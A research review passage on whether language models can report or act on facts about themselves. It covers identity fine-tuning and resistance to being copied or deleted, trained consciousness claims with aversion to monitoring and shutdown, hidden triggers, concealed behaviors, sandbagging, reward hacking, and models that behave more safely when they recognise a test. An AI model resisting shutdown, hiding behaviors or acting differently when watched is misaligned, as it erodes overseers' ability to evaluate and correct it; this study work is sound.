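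The models' reports fit these choices. When asked whether an identical copy was "you", the weights versions answered yes 70 percent of the time, the instance versions never did, and the original models almost never did. Blandfort and Pawar suggested that fine-tuning a model on its own behavioral record can only give it facts to look up. These models seem to have done more than look up a trained answer, because none of the training dialogues involved approving or declining anything.

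Some of the other results depend on wording or the model. When asked what to carry over to a new deployment, the family versions ranked an archive of earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model) first only 2 percent of the time. When the option referred to the model series itself, they ranked it first 63 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the original models. Approval for copying the model rose from 15 percent to between 42 and 53 percent for every definition except instance, where it rose to 24 percent. But in Gemma, approval fell from 69 percent to 12 percent or less.

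### Models trained to claim consciousness

Unlike Hao and Ho, who changed what "I" refers to, Chua and colleagues (2026) changed what the model claims about itself. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims to be conscious, then tested them for preferences that the training text did not mention. The models expressed an aversion to having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. The effects were larger in GPT-4.1 than in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

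The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. A model can be sad about shutdown and still do as it is told, so this cooperation doesn't show that the new preferences existed only in what the models said. To show that a model reports a preference without acting on it, a researcher would need a task in which that preference clearly favors one action, such as a choice between a monitored and an unmonitored way of doing the same work.

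Both experiments test whether a model's choices and preferences follow from a description it has learned, true or not. Neither establishes that the models gained self-knowledge, because no measurement can settle whether "I" refers to the weights or to the running process, and whether language models are conscious is disputed.

### Choosing an option and taking an action

Replying in German is clearly a use of Pangolin's description, because the reply contains no statement about German. Declining a proposal to delete one's weights is closer to a report. The prompt identifies the proposal as being about the model's own deployment and includes a question about what the model wants done. A model that has learned "I end when these weights are gone" can apply that sentence to the proposal and write what a being in its position would presumably say. Human writing contains many characters who object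 to ending, so the model could have learned the objection without the training dialogues.

Hao and Ho measured only choices of this kind, yet they describe some models as making a successor into a continuation of themselves "against the operator's instruction". The scenario describes the model as deciding how to configure the successor and lists three options, but it contains no such instruction.

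The same limit applies to other studies of self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP, and cautions that choosing KEEP does not show a motive to preserve itself. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models to argue for their own continued operation, then had another model talk to them for up to eight turns. A conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation contained clear advocacy but no refusal or deception.

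A test with real actions could give the model tools and a list of server maintenance jobs, without asking for its approval. One job would delete the file that holds its weights, and another would restart its process. A model trained on the weights definition would be acting on that definition if it copied the file first or skipped the deletion, but restarted the process without delay. A model trained on the instance definition should do the reverse. Both should treat jobs involving another model's files and processes as ordinary.

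Unlike a described scenario, such a test would require the model to notice for itself that the file contains its own weights. Protecting the file would also mean leaving a job undone, and the researcher could read the result from the server instead of relying on what the model wrote. Comparing the two definitions would be important because a model may resist shutdown for other reasons. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models with tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

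### When behavior changes and statements do not

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acts on descriptions it has learned, using a task with a definite output. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages according to a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favored a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. A version trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, and then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

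Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still described the charter's clauses correctly and expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

The change in training greatly altered the model's choices but barely changed its reports, so this dissociation was produced by a known intervention. But the model's claim to prefer rules had become false, much as Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuned models described their earlier behavior. It failed to use its knowledge of the charter, not knowledge of its own current tendencies. The new examples also trained the assignment task directly but did not train the conversation, so a larger change in the assignments is unsurprising. Most conditions had only one training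 run.

Many of the dispatcher documents showed an AI applying the charter, so they were not purely declarative either. Two clauses appeared in the documents but played no part in the examples. The documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations of those clauses with descriptions.

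What a model already associates with a statement may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on documents that presented reward hacking, here meaning passing coding tests by exploiting their flaws, as compatible with good behavior. The model endorsed this view even when challenged. Jose and Stastny hoped the training would prevent emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can appear after a model learns something narrowly harmful. Instead, once the model had learned to reward hack, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models trained on them adopted those stances after learning to reward hack, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can create new associations more easily than it can override old ones.

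### Limits on the claim that reports and actions are separate

If reports and actions always depended on separate knowledge, training a model only on statements should change only its statements. GPT-3's German replies are a small but clear counterexample. The choices about replacement by an identical copy are a larger one, though they are less clearly actions. A general barrier between models' statements and their actions therefore can't explain a mismatch in some other experiment. The explanation has to involve something specific to that case, such as conflicting examples, too few paraphrases or a task that is difficult for the model.

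However, successful transfer does not show that a report and an action use the same stored fact. Training on "I am my weights" might change the model's answers about identity and its reactions to deletion separately, so that either could later change without the other. To test this, a researcher could retrain a model trained this way to describe itself as a running process, then repeat the two replacement proposals. If the model now rejected both, its choices would have followed its new description. If it called itself a process but still accepted being replaced by an identical copy, its description would have changed without a matching change in its choices.

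## Can a model describe a behavior it was trained to show?

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a behavior they learned only from examples, even when the prompt contains no examples of it and nobody has trained the models to describe it. They called this behavioral self-awareness. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." The experiment with Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, tested the reverse, whether a model could act on a description it had learned.

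Another of Betley's models learned to make risky bets, which changed how likely it was to choose words such as "risky" to describe the behavior. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, point out that most of these descriptions were structured answers or came from measuring the probability of a word the researchers had picked. Such tests are easier than an open question because the researcher supplies the answer and the model only has to favor it. The tests also need a comparison with questions about other people, since a model trained on risky bets might use the word "risky" more often about anyone.

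Later papers treat this ability as real but limited. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adapter is enough to produce it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, call it unreliable unless researchers train the model further.

### The banned-ingredient study

Agarwal found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, learned to leave five banned ingredients out of its recipes but did not describe this habit. The ingredients were garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. In the supervised version of the training, the model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, software replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute (olive oil for butter, for instance), and the model then trained on the edited recipes. These examples never mentioned a ban. In the reinforcement version, the model wrote recipes and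 received a higher reward the more of the five ingredients it left out.

Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes.

| Question and measure | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What would you use?** Answers with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| **What would a professional chef use?** Answers with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| **What would a traditional chef use that you would avoid?** Banned ingredients named, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
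| **You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which?** Answers with at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Agarwal's main test of compliance, in the top row, is a hypothetical question, so the evidence of use comes from the separate recipe-writing test. None of the five ingredients appeared in 93.7 percent of the recipes after supervised training and 96 percent after reinforcement learning. The model had learned to avoid the ingredients, yet it almost never named them when asked what it avoided.

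The fall from 0.48 to 0.16 does not show a loss of self-knowledge, because the untrained model had no ban to know about. It said it would use at least one of the five ingredients in 96 percent of the dishes, so when it named some of them as ingredients it would avoid, it was probably just going along with the question. In a further experiment, Agarwal rewarded the model for leaving out the ingredients when it described its own cooking and for including them when it described a chef's. The model ended up including them almost everywhere, so it had no habit of avoiding them to report, but it still named 0.76 of the five as ingredients it avoided, the highest score in the study.

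The answers about chefs suggest a simpler explanation for the low scores. After training, the model often left garlic and butter out of a professional chef's traditional dishes too, although it had known before training that chefs use them. It seems to have learned to avoid writing the words "garlic" and "butter", which makes the ban harder to report because a report would have to include them. Agarwal reaches a similar conclusion, and notes that the reward, which depended only on missing ingredients, did more damage than the edited recipes.

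A fairer question would let the model answer without writing a banned word. A researcher could ask "Do you cook with garlic?" and compare the answer with the model's answers about onions and other permitted ingredients. The researcher would also need a better maximum score than five, because Agarwal's question is about a particular dish, and a perfect answer for spaghetti aglio e olio would name only garlic.

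As evidence that the form of the question matters, Agarwal reports that the model could predict whether its recipes would include a banned ingredient. For each dish and each banned ingredient, Agarwal compared what the model said it would personally use with the recipe it then wrote. They agreed 87.8 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would be right 77.4 percent of the time, and the best probe of the model's activations reached 83.8 percent. Agarwal concludes that the model could use information about its constraint and failed only when it had to list what it avoided.

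However, these numbers don't seem to come from a model that follows the ban. If 94 percent of recipes contain none of the five ingredients, at least 94 percent must lack garlic, but only 19 percent of the recipes behind this comparison did. They may have come from the untrained model or from a failed training run. If the model did follow the ban, a researcher could be right at least 94 percent of the time by always predicting "none of the five", so 87.8 percent would be a poor result.

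The contrast between the two questions does not depend on this comparison, because the trained model's answers about what it would use fit its recipes well. But listing the ingredients for a dish is very close to writing the recipe, and the same habit can produce both. Only the question about what it avoids requires the model to represent the habit as a fact about itself, or at least to compare its own recipes with someone else's.

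Agarwal also tried to teach the model to answer by supplementing the 900 recipes with 20 questions and answers that named all five ingredients. The score for listing avoided ingredients stayed at 0.16. But on the question which states that the model was trained to avoid ingredients, the share of answers naming at least one rose from 19 to 43 percent. This was a single run. Compliance also fell to 78 percent, so part of the improvement may have come from the model avoiding the words less often.

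### Naming a hidden trigger

Some learned behaviors appear only when the prompt contains a certain cue, called a trigger. Models rarely report such behaviors without help. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B to have one such behavior each, then asked each version 100 general questions about itself, five times each. They counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behavior. A version that switched to French after a rare marker had a hit rate of 17 percent. Two versions whose triggers changed the format or phrasing of their answers had a hit rate of zero. A version trained to give false answers reached 39 percent, but it also misbehaved more than usual when its trigger was absent.

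This pattern makes sense if a model describes its current behavior. A general question about its habits doesn't contain the trigger, so whatever the trigger activates is probably inactive while the model answers. "I reply in the user's language" is then true of the current conversation, though not of conversations that contain the trigger.

Naming the trigger is harder still, because the model has to produce it without a reminder, whereas acting on it only requires recognizing it in the prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows Betley and colleagues in attributing the difficulty to the "reversal curse": language models that learn to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. Training teaches the model to go from the trigger to the behavior, but to name the trigger it has to work back from the behavior.

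One remedy is to add reversed copies of the training examples, in which the response comes first and the model has to supply the prompt. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's team found that this worked for GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Shen and colleagues tried it on two models about a tenth the size of that Llama model. They gave each model 200 guesses at the trigger and scored how closely its best guess overlapped with the real one, where 1 is an exact match. Both models scored 0 without reversed examples and only 0.02 and 0.04 with them.

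Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model guessed a trigger, software inserted the guess into ten prompts, and the reward depended mainly on how often the hidden behavior appeared. After this training, the scores for five triggers ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 with only five guesses. For four of the five triggers, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training, which they describe as the abrupt emergence of self-awareness.

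The model may have found the triggers by trial and error alone, using the reward to learn which guesses worked. The remaining case supports this explanation, because a model trained to write insecure code under a certain condition found many ordinary phrases that also produced insecure code but were not the implanted trigger, and its reward rose gradually as it found them. A useful control would be to have a clean model guess while the rewards still come from the model with the trigger. If the clean model found the trigger just as quickly, search alone would explain the result. If it took much longer, that would suggest that the original model started with some information about its own trigger, perhaps from the reversed examples.

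### Missing, out of reach or withheld

To learn how to tell whether a model is withholding knowledge or lacks it, researchers need models for which they already know which is true. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it.

One of their models learned the user's gender from 500 questions and answers, on subjects such as health, in which every answer fit a woman. The text never stated her gender. Other examples taught the model to say that it didn't know. The researchers then gave it questions with two options, where the right choice depended on the user's gender and the question itself gave no clue. It did much better than the original model, and about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. (The fact is about the user, so it is a self-fact only in the broad sense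 that the user is part of the model's situation.)

When asked directly, this model said it had no information about the user's gender. While it wrote this, its activations contained strong signals associated with the female gender, although Cywiński and colleagues chose the published examples for their clarity. Some changes to the conversation also led their models to state the secret outright.

Cywiński and colleagues take the models' high scores on tasks that depend on the secret as confirmation that the models are aware of it. But the scores measure whether a model uses the secret, and a model could learn to give answers that suit a woman without representing the user's gender in a form it could state. The disclosures are better evidence of withheld knowledge, particularly those from another of their models, which learned to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training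 data. A model is very unlikely to guess an arbitrary word by chance, whereas it would often guess the user's gender correctly from two options.

Agarwal's model doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody trained it to deny anything. But training made it less likely to write the names of the ingredients, which could hide a fact as effectively as training it to keep a secret. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking questions whose answers would include those words without revealing the model's habit. Agarwal's model left garlic out of answers about chefs, whereas a model trained only to hide its own habit should still say that chefs use garlic.

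It is much harder to show that a model has no reportable knowledge at all, because however many questions fail, another might have worked. Some researchers therefore train the model to answer and see whether that helps.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues developed an introspection adapter, which makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They made it as follows.

1. They started with one model, M (Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments), and fine-tuned about 600 copies of it. Each copy had its own adapter, Δᵢ, which gave it a known behavior. For example, one copy brought up tidal pools in any context, and another introduced errors when a user asked it to fix spelling.
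2. For each copy, they paired general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, with first-person answers that described its behavior.
3. They kept M and all the Δᵢ fixed and trained one new adapter, A, on these questions and answers. All the copies shared A.
4. They used some copies that they had held back from this training to reduce false reports. These copies answered questions with A attached, another model scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10, and further training made A favor the accurate answers.

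In the third step, the training minimizes

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)],

where x is a question, y is the correct description, p is the probability that the model with both adapters gives to that description, and E is the average over all the copies and questions.

The copies receive much the same questions, so only Δᵢ indicates which description is correct. Suppose two copies, one that avoids garlic and one that mentions tidal pools, are both asked "Do you have any quirks?" If A made the copies answer identically, the best it could do would be to give each description a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 if A instead makes each copy give its own description a probability of 0.9. The training therefore favors an A that makes the answer depend on what each copy has learned.

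Shenoy and colleagues tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models made by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues. Each model has one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user or opposition to AI regulation, and has been further trained not to confess. An AI agent questions the model, with or without an extra tool, and makes ten predictions about the model's behavior. It succeeds if any prediction is right. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that examines the model's internals.

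The agent's success depends on its skill at questioning as well as on the adapter. A more direct result is that the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. But Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often invents behaviors, so one correct description among many could be chance. A researcher could estimate how many of the 50 were lucky by counting how often the adapter gives the same description for AuditBench models with other behaviors.

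Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter attached, 33.0 percent of their answers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models without that behavior. The details were usually wrong. The answers often said the model would get a certain subject wrong unless the user supplied a password, as in the adapter's own training examples. So the adapter seems to have detected roughly the right kind of behavior and filled in the details from its training.

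A further model had learned 52 habits that exploited the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. Over 100 questions, it described 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, possibly because the adapter had been trained to report one behavior per model. An accurate list of a model's habits can therefore leave out the reason it has them.

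### Does an adapter uncover a report or build one?

If an adapter gets a fine-tuned model to describe its trained behavior, this shows that the fine-tuned weights contain information about the behavior. This would be true of almost any fine-tuned model, since its weights produce the behavior. It is harder to tell whether the adapter activated an ability the model already had to turn that information into a statement about itself, or created that ability. The model had self-knowledge that it failed to report only if the ability was already there.

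Shenoy and colleagues favor the view that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. Their best evidence comes from much smaller adapters on Qwen3 14B. One added a single list of numbers to the activations at one layer and more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The list is the same for every copy of the model, so it can't contain the descriptions itself, and it is too simple to create much of a new ability. Another adapter, which reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction, reached 69 percent of the full adapter's performance.

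Some of the correct answers may be examples of the behavior itself. A model that brings up tidal pools in any context will probably do so when asked about its quirks, and a grader could count that as a report. This can't explain reports of behaviors such as cheating on coding tests, because a model doesn't cheat on a test by talking about itself.

Adapters trained on more categories of behavior were much better at describing new behaviors. Adapters for Qwen3 14B correctly described 20.5 percent of new behaviors from the training categories after training on one category, and 64.4 percent after training on seven. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9 percent with one category to 10.0 percent with five, and then stopped improving. If the adapter only switched on an existing ability, practice with one category should be enough. The benefit of variety could mean that the adapter has to learn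 to read many different traces of fine-tuning, although a wider range of examples might also just teach it what sort of answer the researchers want.

The independent tests by Kutsyk and Zieliński also suggest that the adapter depends on particular traces. They applied a published introspection adapter to versions of Qwen3 14B with seven hidden behaviors. The hit rate was 100 percent for a model that worked French phrases into its English answers and zero for one that switched to French entirely. When they trained the phrase-inserting behavior into the model with a larger adapter and different settings, the hit rate fell from 100 to 10 percent. People who can report a habit don't usually lose that ability because they picked up the habit slightly differently. Where the adapter failed completely, more than 99 percent of the model's answers confidently described some other behavior.

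Another result suggests that the adapter is better at helping a model report changes than at helping it report what it is like. Shenoy and colleagues trained a new adapter on copies of each of two AuditBench models. Every copy had the AuditBench behavior, so the behavior never distinguished one copy from another. With the new adapters, the models reported it in 8 and 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the behavior was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter the rate was zero, so the adapters had learned something more general than how to detect the latest change.

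Kutsyk and Zieliński's method explicitly builds a connection between a model's trained behavior and its self-reports. They run a fine-tuned model on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and use the average difference in its activations as a direction that represents the behavior. They then train a reporting adapter for that one model, which keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The average hit rate across the seven behaviors and a control model with no hidden behavior was 66 percent, compared with 39 percent for the published introspection adapter. Replacing the direction with a random one produced no correct reports.

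This shows that the model can describe a behavior if someone makes the relevant activations available while it answers, but not that they would have been available without that help. In both methods, the reports usually left out the trigger or invented one. For example, a model might correctly say that it switches to French but wrongly claim that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish.

The reports do at least depend on what the model has learned to do. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved versions of the French-switching model at five points in its training and made a reporting adapter for each. The hit rate was at most 8 percent for versions that rarely switched to French and above 50 percent for versions that switched reliably. All five versions were trained on the same data, so the adapters were not just repeating a description of it.

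Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapter gives models introspection in the strict sense, which would require a model to know facts about itself that nobody could work out from its training data alone. Researchers could test for this by giving a second model the same fine-tuning examples, or a record of the first model's behavior, and training it to describe that behavior. If the second model's descriptions were just as good, the first model would have no special access to its own habits.

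Attaching an adapter could also change the behavior, as fine-tuning did in Blandfort and Pawar's study. If the garlic model started using garlic with the adapter attached, "I avoid garlic" would be true only of the original model. Developers looking for hidden behaviors can accept this, because they only need to learn about the original. Anyone who wants to call the statement a self-report should check that the model still avoids garlic with the adapter attached.

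### Checking a description by using it

Hewitt and colleagues studied a model's descriptions of its own behavior without training it to report or changing any of its existing weights. They added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word. The training prompts were questions such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer," with the new word in the blank. The training answers for one word were all a single sentence long, while those for others were flattering, wrong or full of the word "like".

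When asked what each word meant, Gemma described the one that produced wrong answers as a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. No training example had defined the word, so Gemma's existing weights must have been able to turn the numbers learned for it into a description. This is better evidence that the ability existed before training than the success of an introspection adapter, which is trained on descriptions. But a model that can say what a word makes it do may still be unable to describe a habit spread through its weights.

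Hewitt and colleagues tested whether Gemma's description of a new word had the same effect as the word itself. They asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. They then put this instruction in the prompt in place of the word. The score is (x − b) / (t − b), where b measures Gemma's usual answers, t the training answers, and x Gemma's answers with the instruction. A score of 0 percent means the instruction had no measured effect, and 100 percent means Gemma's answers matched the training answers on this measure.

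| Trained behavior | With the new word | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-sentence answers** | 98% | 98% |
| **Flattery** | 103% | 100% |
| **Refusal** | 95% | 76% |
| **Frequent use of "like"** | 103% | 32% |
| **Wrong answers** | 103% | 127% |
| **Average of all seven behaviors** | 92% | 83% |

Some of the credit may belong to Gemini, which wrote the final instructions. Gemma's answers about the word for frequent "like" used "like" many times, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its instruction on this pattern rather than on Gemma's descriptions of the word. If so, Gemini was describing Gemma's behavior as an outside observer. A score above 100 percent also doesn't mean that a description is especially good. The instruction for wrong answers was to reply with random words or strings of characters, which made Gemma's answers worse than the training examples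 but described those examples poorly.

The method can also find accurate descriptions that a person would reject. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65 percent of the gap to the training answers. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A grader comparing "lack" with the phrase "single-sentence answers" would have failed the model, even though its answer captured much of the trained word's effect.

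The same check could help with the garlic model. A researcher could ask it to describe its cooking, give that description to the untrained model as an instruction, and compare the two models' recipes for the same dishes. The trained model might say that it cooks Scandinavian food. If that instruction makes the untrained model leave garlic, butter and soy sauce out of the same dishes, the trained model has described its behavior well without naming any banned ingredient. If the untrained model leaves out only the soy sauce, the description has missed the avoidance of garlic and butter.

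## Do models react to being tested without saying that they noticed?

Whether a model is being tested can change from one conversation to the next, unlike a fixed habit such as avoiding garlic, so the model has to work it out from the prompt each time. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness is verbalized if the model states it, usually in the reasoning it writes before answering, and unverbalized if it does not.

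Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave with real users. If a model refuses to write a phishing email because it has recognized a test, its refusal is poor evidence of what it would do for a real user. Researchers can account for this when they interpret the result if the model's reasoning mentions the test, but otherwise they may never find out that the model reacted to being tested.

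### Signal, statement and behavior

In the phishing example, researchers can measure whether the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, whether the model writes that it is being tested, and whether it responds differently because of the test. Any of these can occur without the others.

A probe may distinguish tests from ordinary chats even if nothing the model writes depends on the difference. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a successful probe as evidence that the information is accessible, not that the model uses it. A model may also mention a test and then refuse a request it would have refused anyway. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, quote reasoning such as "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance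 with such requests", which could be a stock remark about any suspicious request. Finally, a model may behave differently because a prompt is laid out like an exam, without representing that anyone is testing it.

Layout strongly affects how well models recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. Gemma 2 9B rated a test as more test-like than an ordinary conversation 68 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. On prompts where the layout no longer indicated the purpose, the figure was 51 percent.

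Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' internal signals of being tested with what the models said about it, prompt by prompt. In each of six open models, a probe separated test prompts from real user prompts fairly well at its best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, the probe's score barely predicted which answers mentioned a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction in the model's activations predicted this just as well.

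This is weaker evidence of a dissociation than it seems. All 1,000 prompts came from a test, so if a model recognized every one of them, the probe would have had little variation to detect. The measure of stated awareness also varied widely with the grading instructions. A language model that graded the answers from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, found signs of awareness in about 3 to 6 percent of the answers from fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3. When it graded the same answers from 0 to 100, it gave between 57 and 67 percent of them a score above zero.

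The gap also appears in commercial models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified a test when asked afterwards** | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| **Mentioned a test without being asked** | 11.0% | 2.3% |

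Judged only by its unprompted remarks, the newer model would seem to have recognized fewer tests. But asking a model about testing may prompt it to look for signs of a test, so the 45.5 percent figure does not show how often the model had recognized one while working.

### Does the statement change behavior?

Researchers can test whether a model's statements about being tested affect its behavior by editing its reasoning. They insert a sentence such as "this is probably a test", or delete one that the model wrote, then let the model continue and see whether its behavior changes.

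Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with open reasoning models. According to Jonnalagadda (2026), they inserted or removed such sentences partway through the reasoning. They also compared the models' unedited responses. Heidari and colleagues describe the causal effect on benchmark behavior as limited.

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found a larger effect. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that they sampled models on about 19 benchmarks and had another model flag reasoning that considered whether the prompt was a test. Models that mentioned tests tended to behave more safely. This correlation could arise because obviously harmful requests lead to both refusals and suspicion. But Aranguri and Bloom also manipulated the reasoning text, and Heidari and colleagues report that verbalized awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse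 more often on the safety benchmark FORTRESS.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, in which a model hides something relevant from the people it works for. In counterfactual experiments, they inserted or removed reasoning about evaluation and measured how often the model then acted covertly. It did so less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test. Some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may therefore come from the models recognizing that they are being tested.

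These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different behavior. Noticing a test does little to help a model answer an exam question, but it could easily change a borderline decision about whether to refuse a request. Also, if a model already refuses 99 percent of requests, its refusal rate can rise by at most one percentage point.

The content of the remark may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from "the user is testing my boundaries". On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote the first kind of remark. If remarks about ability raised compliance from 50 to 65 percent and remarks about boundaries lowered it from 50 to 35 percent, a study with equal numbers of each would find an average effect of zero, even though both kinds affected compliance.

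Abdelnabi and Salem steered three open models toward or away from test awareness and gave them harmful tasks that named real websites. Steering Qwen3 away from awareness doubled how often it carried out these tasks, but the effect varied between models.

A model that has already recognized a test internally could also keep reacting to it after a researcher deletes the sentence in which the model says so. The small effect that Knecht and colleagues found is therefore evidence that the sentence adds little, but not that the models ignore tests.

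### Separating the sentence from its cause

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the effect of a model's sentences about testing from the effect of their internal cause. They looked for neurons (here, individual numbers in a model's activations) whose values differed between those sentences and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average value outside such sentences.

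Between 13 and 52 percent of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing the activations of 5,000 neurons reduced that share to at most 1.4 percent, while fixing random neurons had little effect. Fixing the 5,000 neurons also reduced refusals of harmful requests in QwQ-32B, the model studied most closely.

Feng and colleagues then examined questions on which QwQ-32B mentioned no test either with or without their intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while fixing random neurons reduced them to 54.5 percent. The loss of statements about being tested can't explain the drop to 46.4 percent, because the model made no such statements on these questions even without the intervention.

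To divide up the fall in refusals, they compared three conditions: A, with no intervention; B, with the neurons fixed; and C, with the neurons fixed but their effect along a "refusal direction" restored. This is a direction in the activations that distinguishes refusing from complying. If r is the refusal rate in each condition, then

r(B) − r(A) = [r(C) − r(A)] + [r(B) − r(C)].

The last bracket is the part that depends on the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues split the other bracket by whether the model had mentioned a test in condition A.

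| Part of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses that had mentioned a test | 4–10% |
| Responses that had not mentioned a test | 39–47% |
| Effect through the refusal direction | 48–57% |

The first row shows the most that the missing statements could explain outside the refusal direction, and its margin of error includes zero. The second row could reflect weaker unverbalized awareness or any other internal change.

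The effect through the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues treat it as a separate function of the same neurons. But if a neuron activates when the model recognizes a test, and this makes refusal more likely, that could be how the model reacts to being tested. Alternatively, these neurons might respond to anything suspicious. One makes words such as "refuse" and "avoid" more likely, and another does the same for "probe", "test" and "careful". A researcher could check this by applying the same intervention to harmful requests in ordinary conversations. If refusals fell just as much there, the neurons would be producing general caution.

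Steering toward or away from test awareness has the same problem, because the direction may also contain some of what makes a model refuse.

### Reacting without a statement

Heidari and colleagues describe a study in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks but did not express any awareness of being tested.

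One explanation is that the models learned what tests look like, recognized the benchmarks and behaved better because of it. Another is that the documents made them more cautious everywhere. A text about safety tests has to explain which behavior scores well, so models may also learn from it that a good model refuses certain requests. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, documents about an AI's rules changed the AI's choices, and this did not require the AI to notice a test.

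The two explanations make different predictions about requests that don't look like tests. In this example, the refusal rates are invented.

| | Benchmark requests | Similar requests in ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 60% | 60% |
| **After training, if the model recognizes tests** | 80% | 60% |
| **After training, if it is more cautious everywhere** | 80% | 80% |

If a model scores higher on a benchmark without saying that it noticed a test, the result fits both of the last two rows. To show that the model used the fact that it was being tested, researchers would need to find that the improvement depended on signs of a test. Even then, the model might have been reacting to the format without any idea of what a test is.

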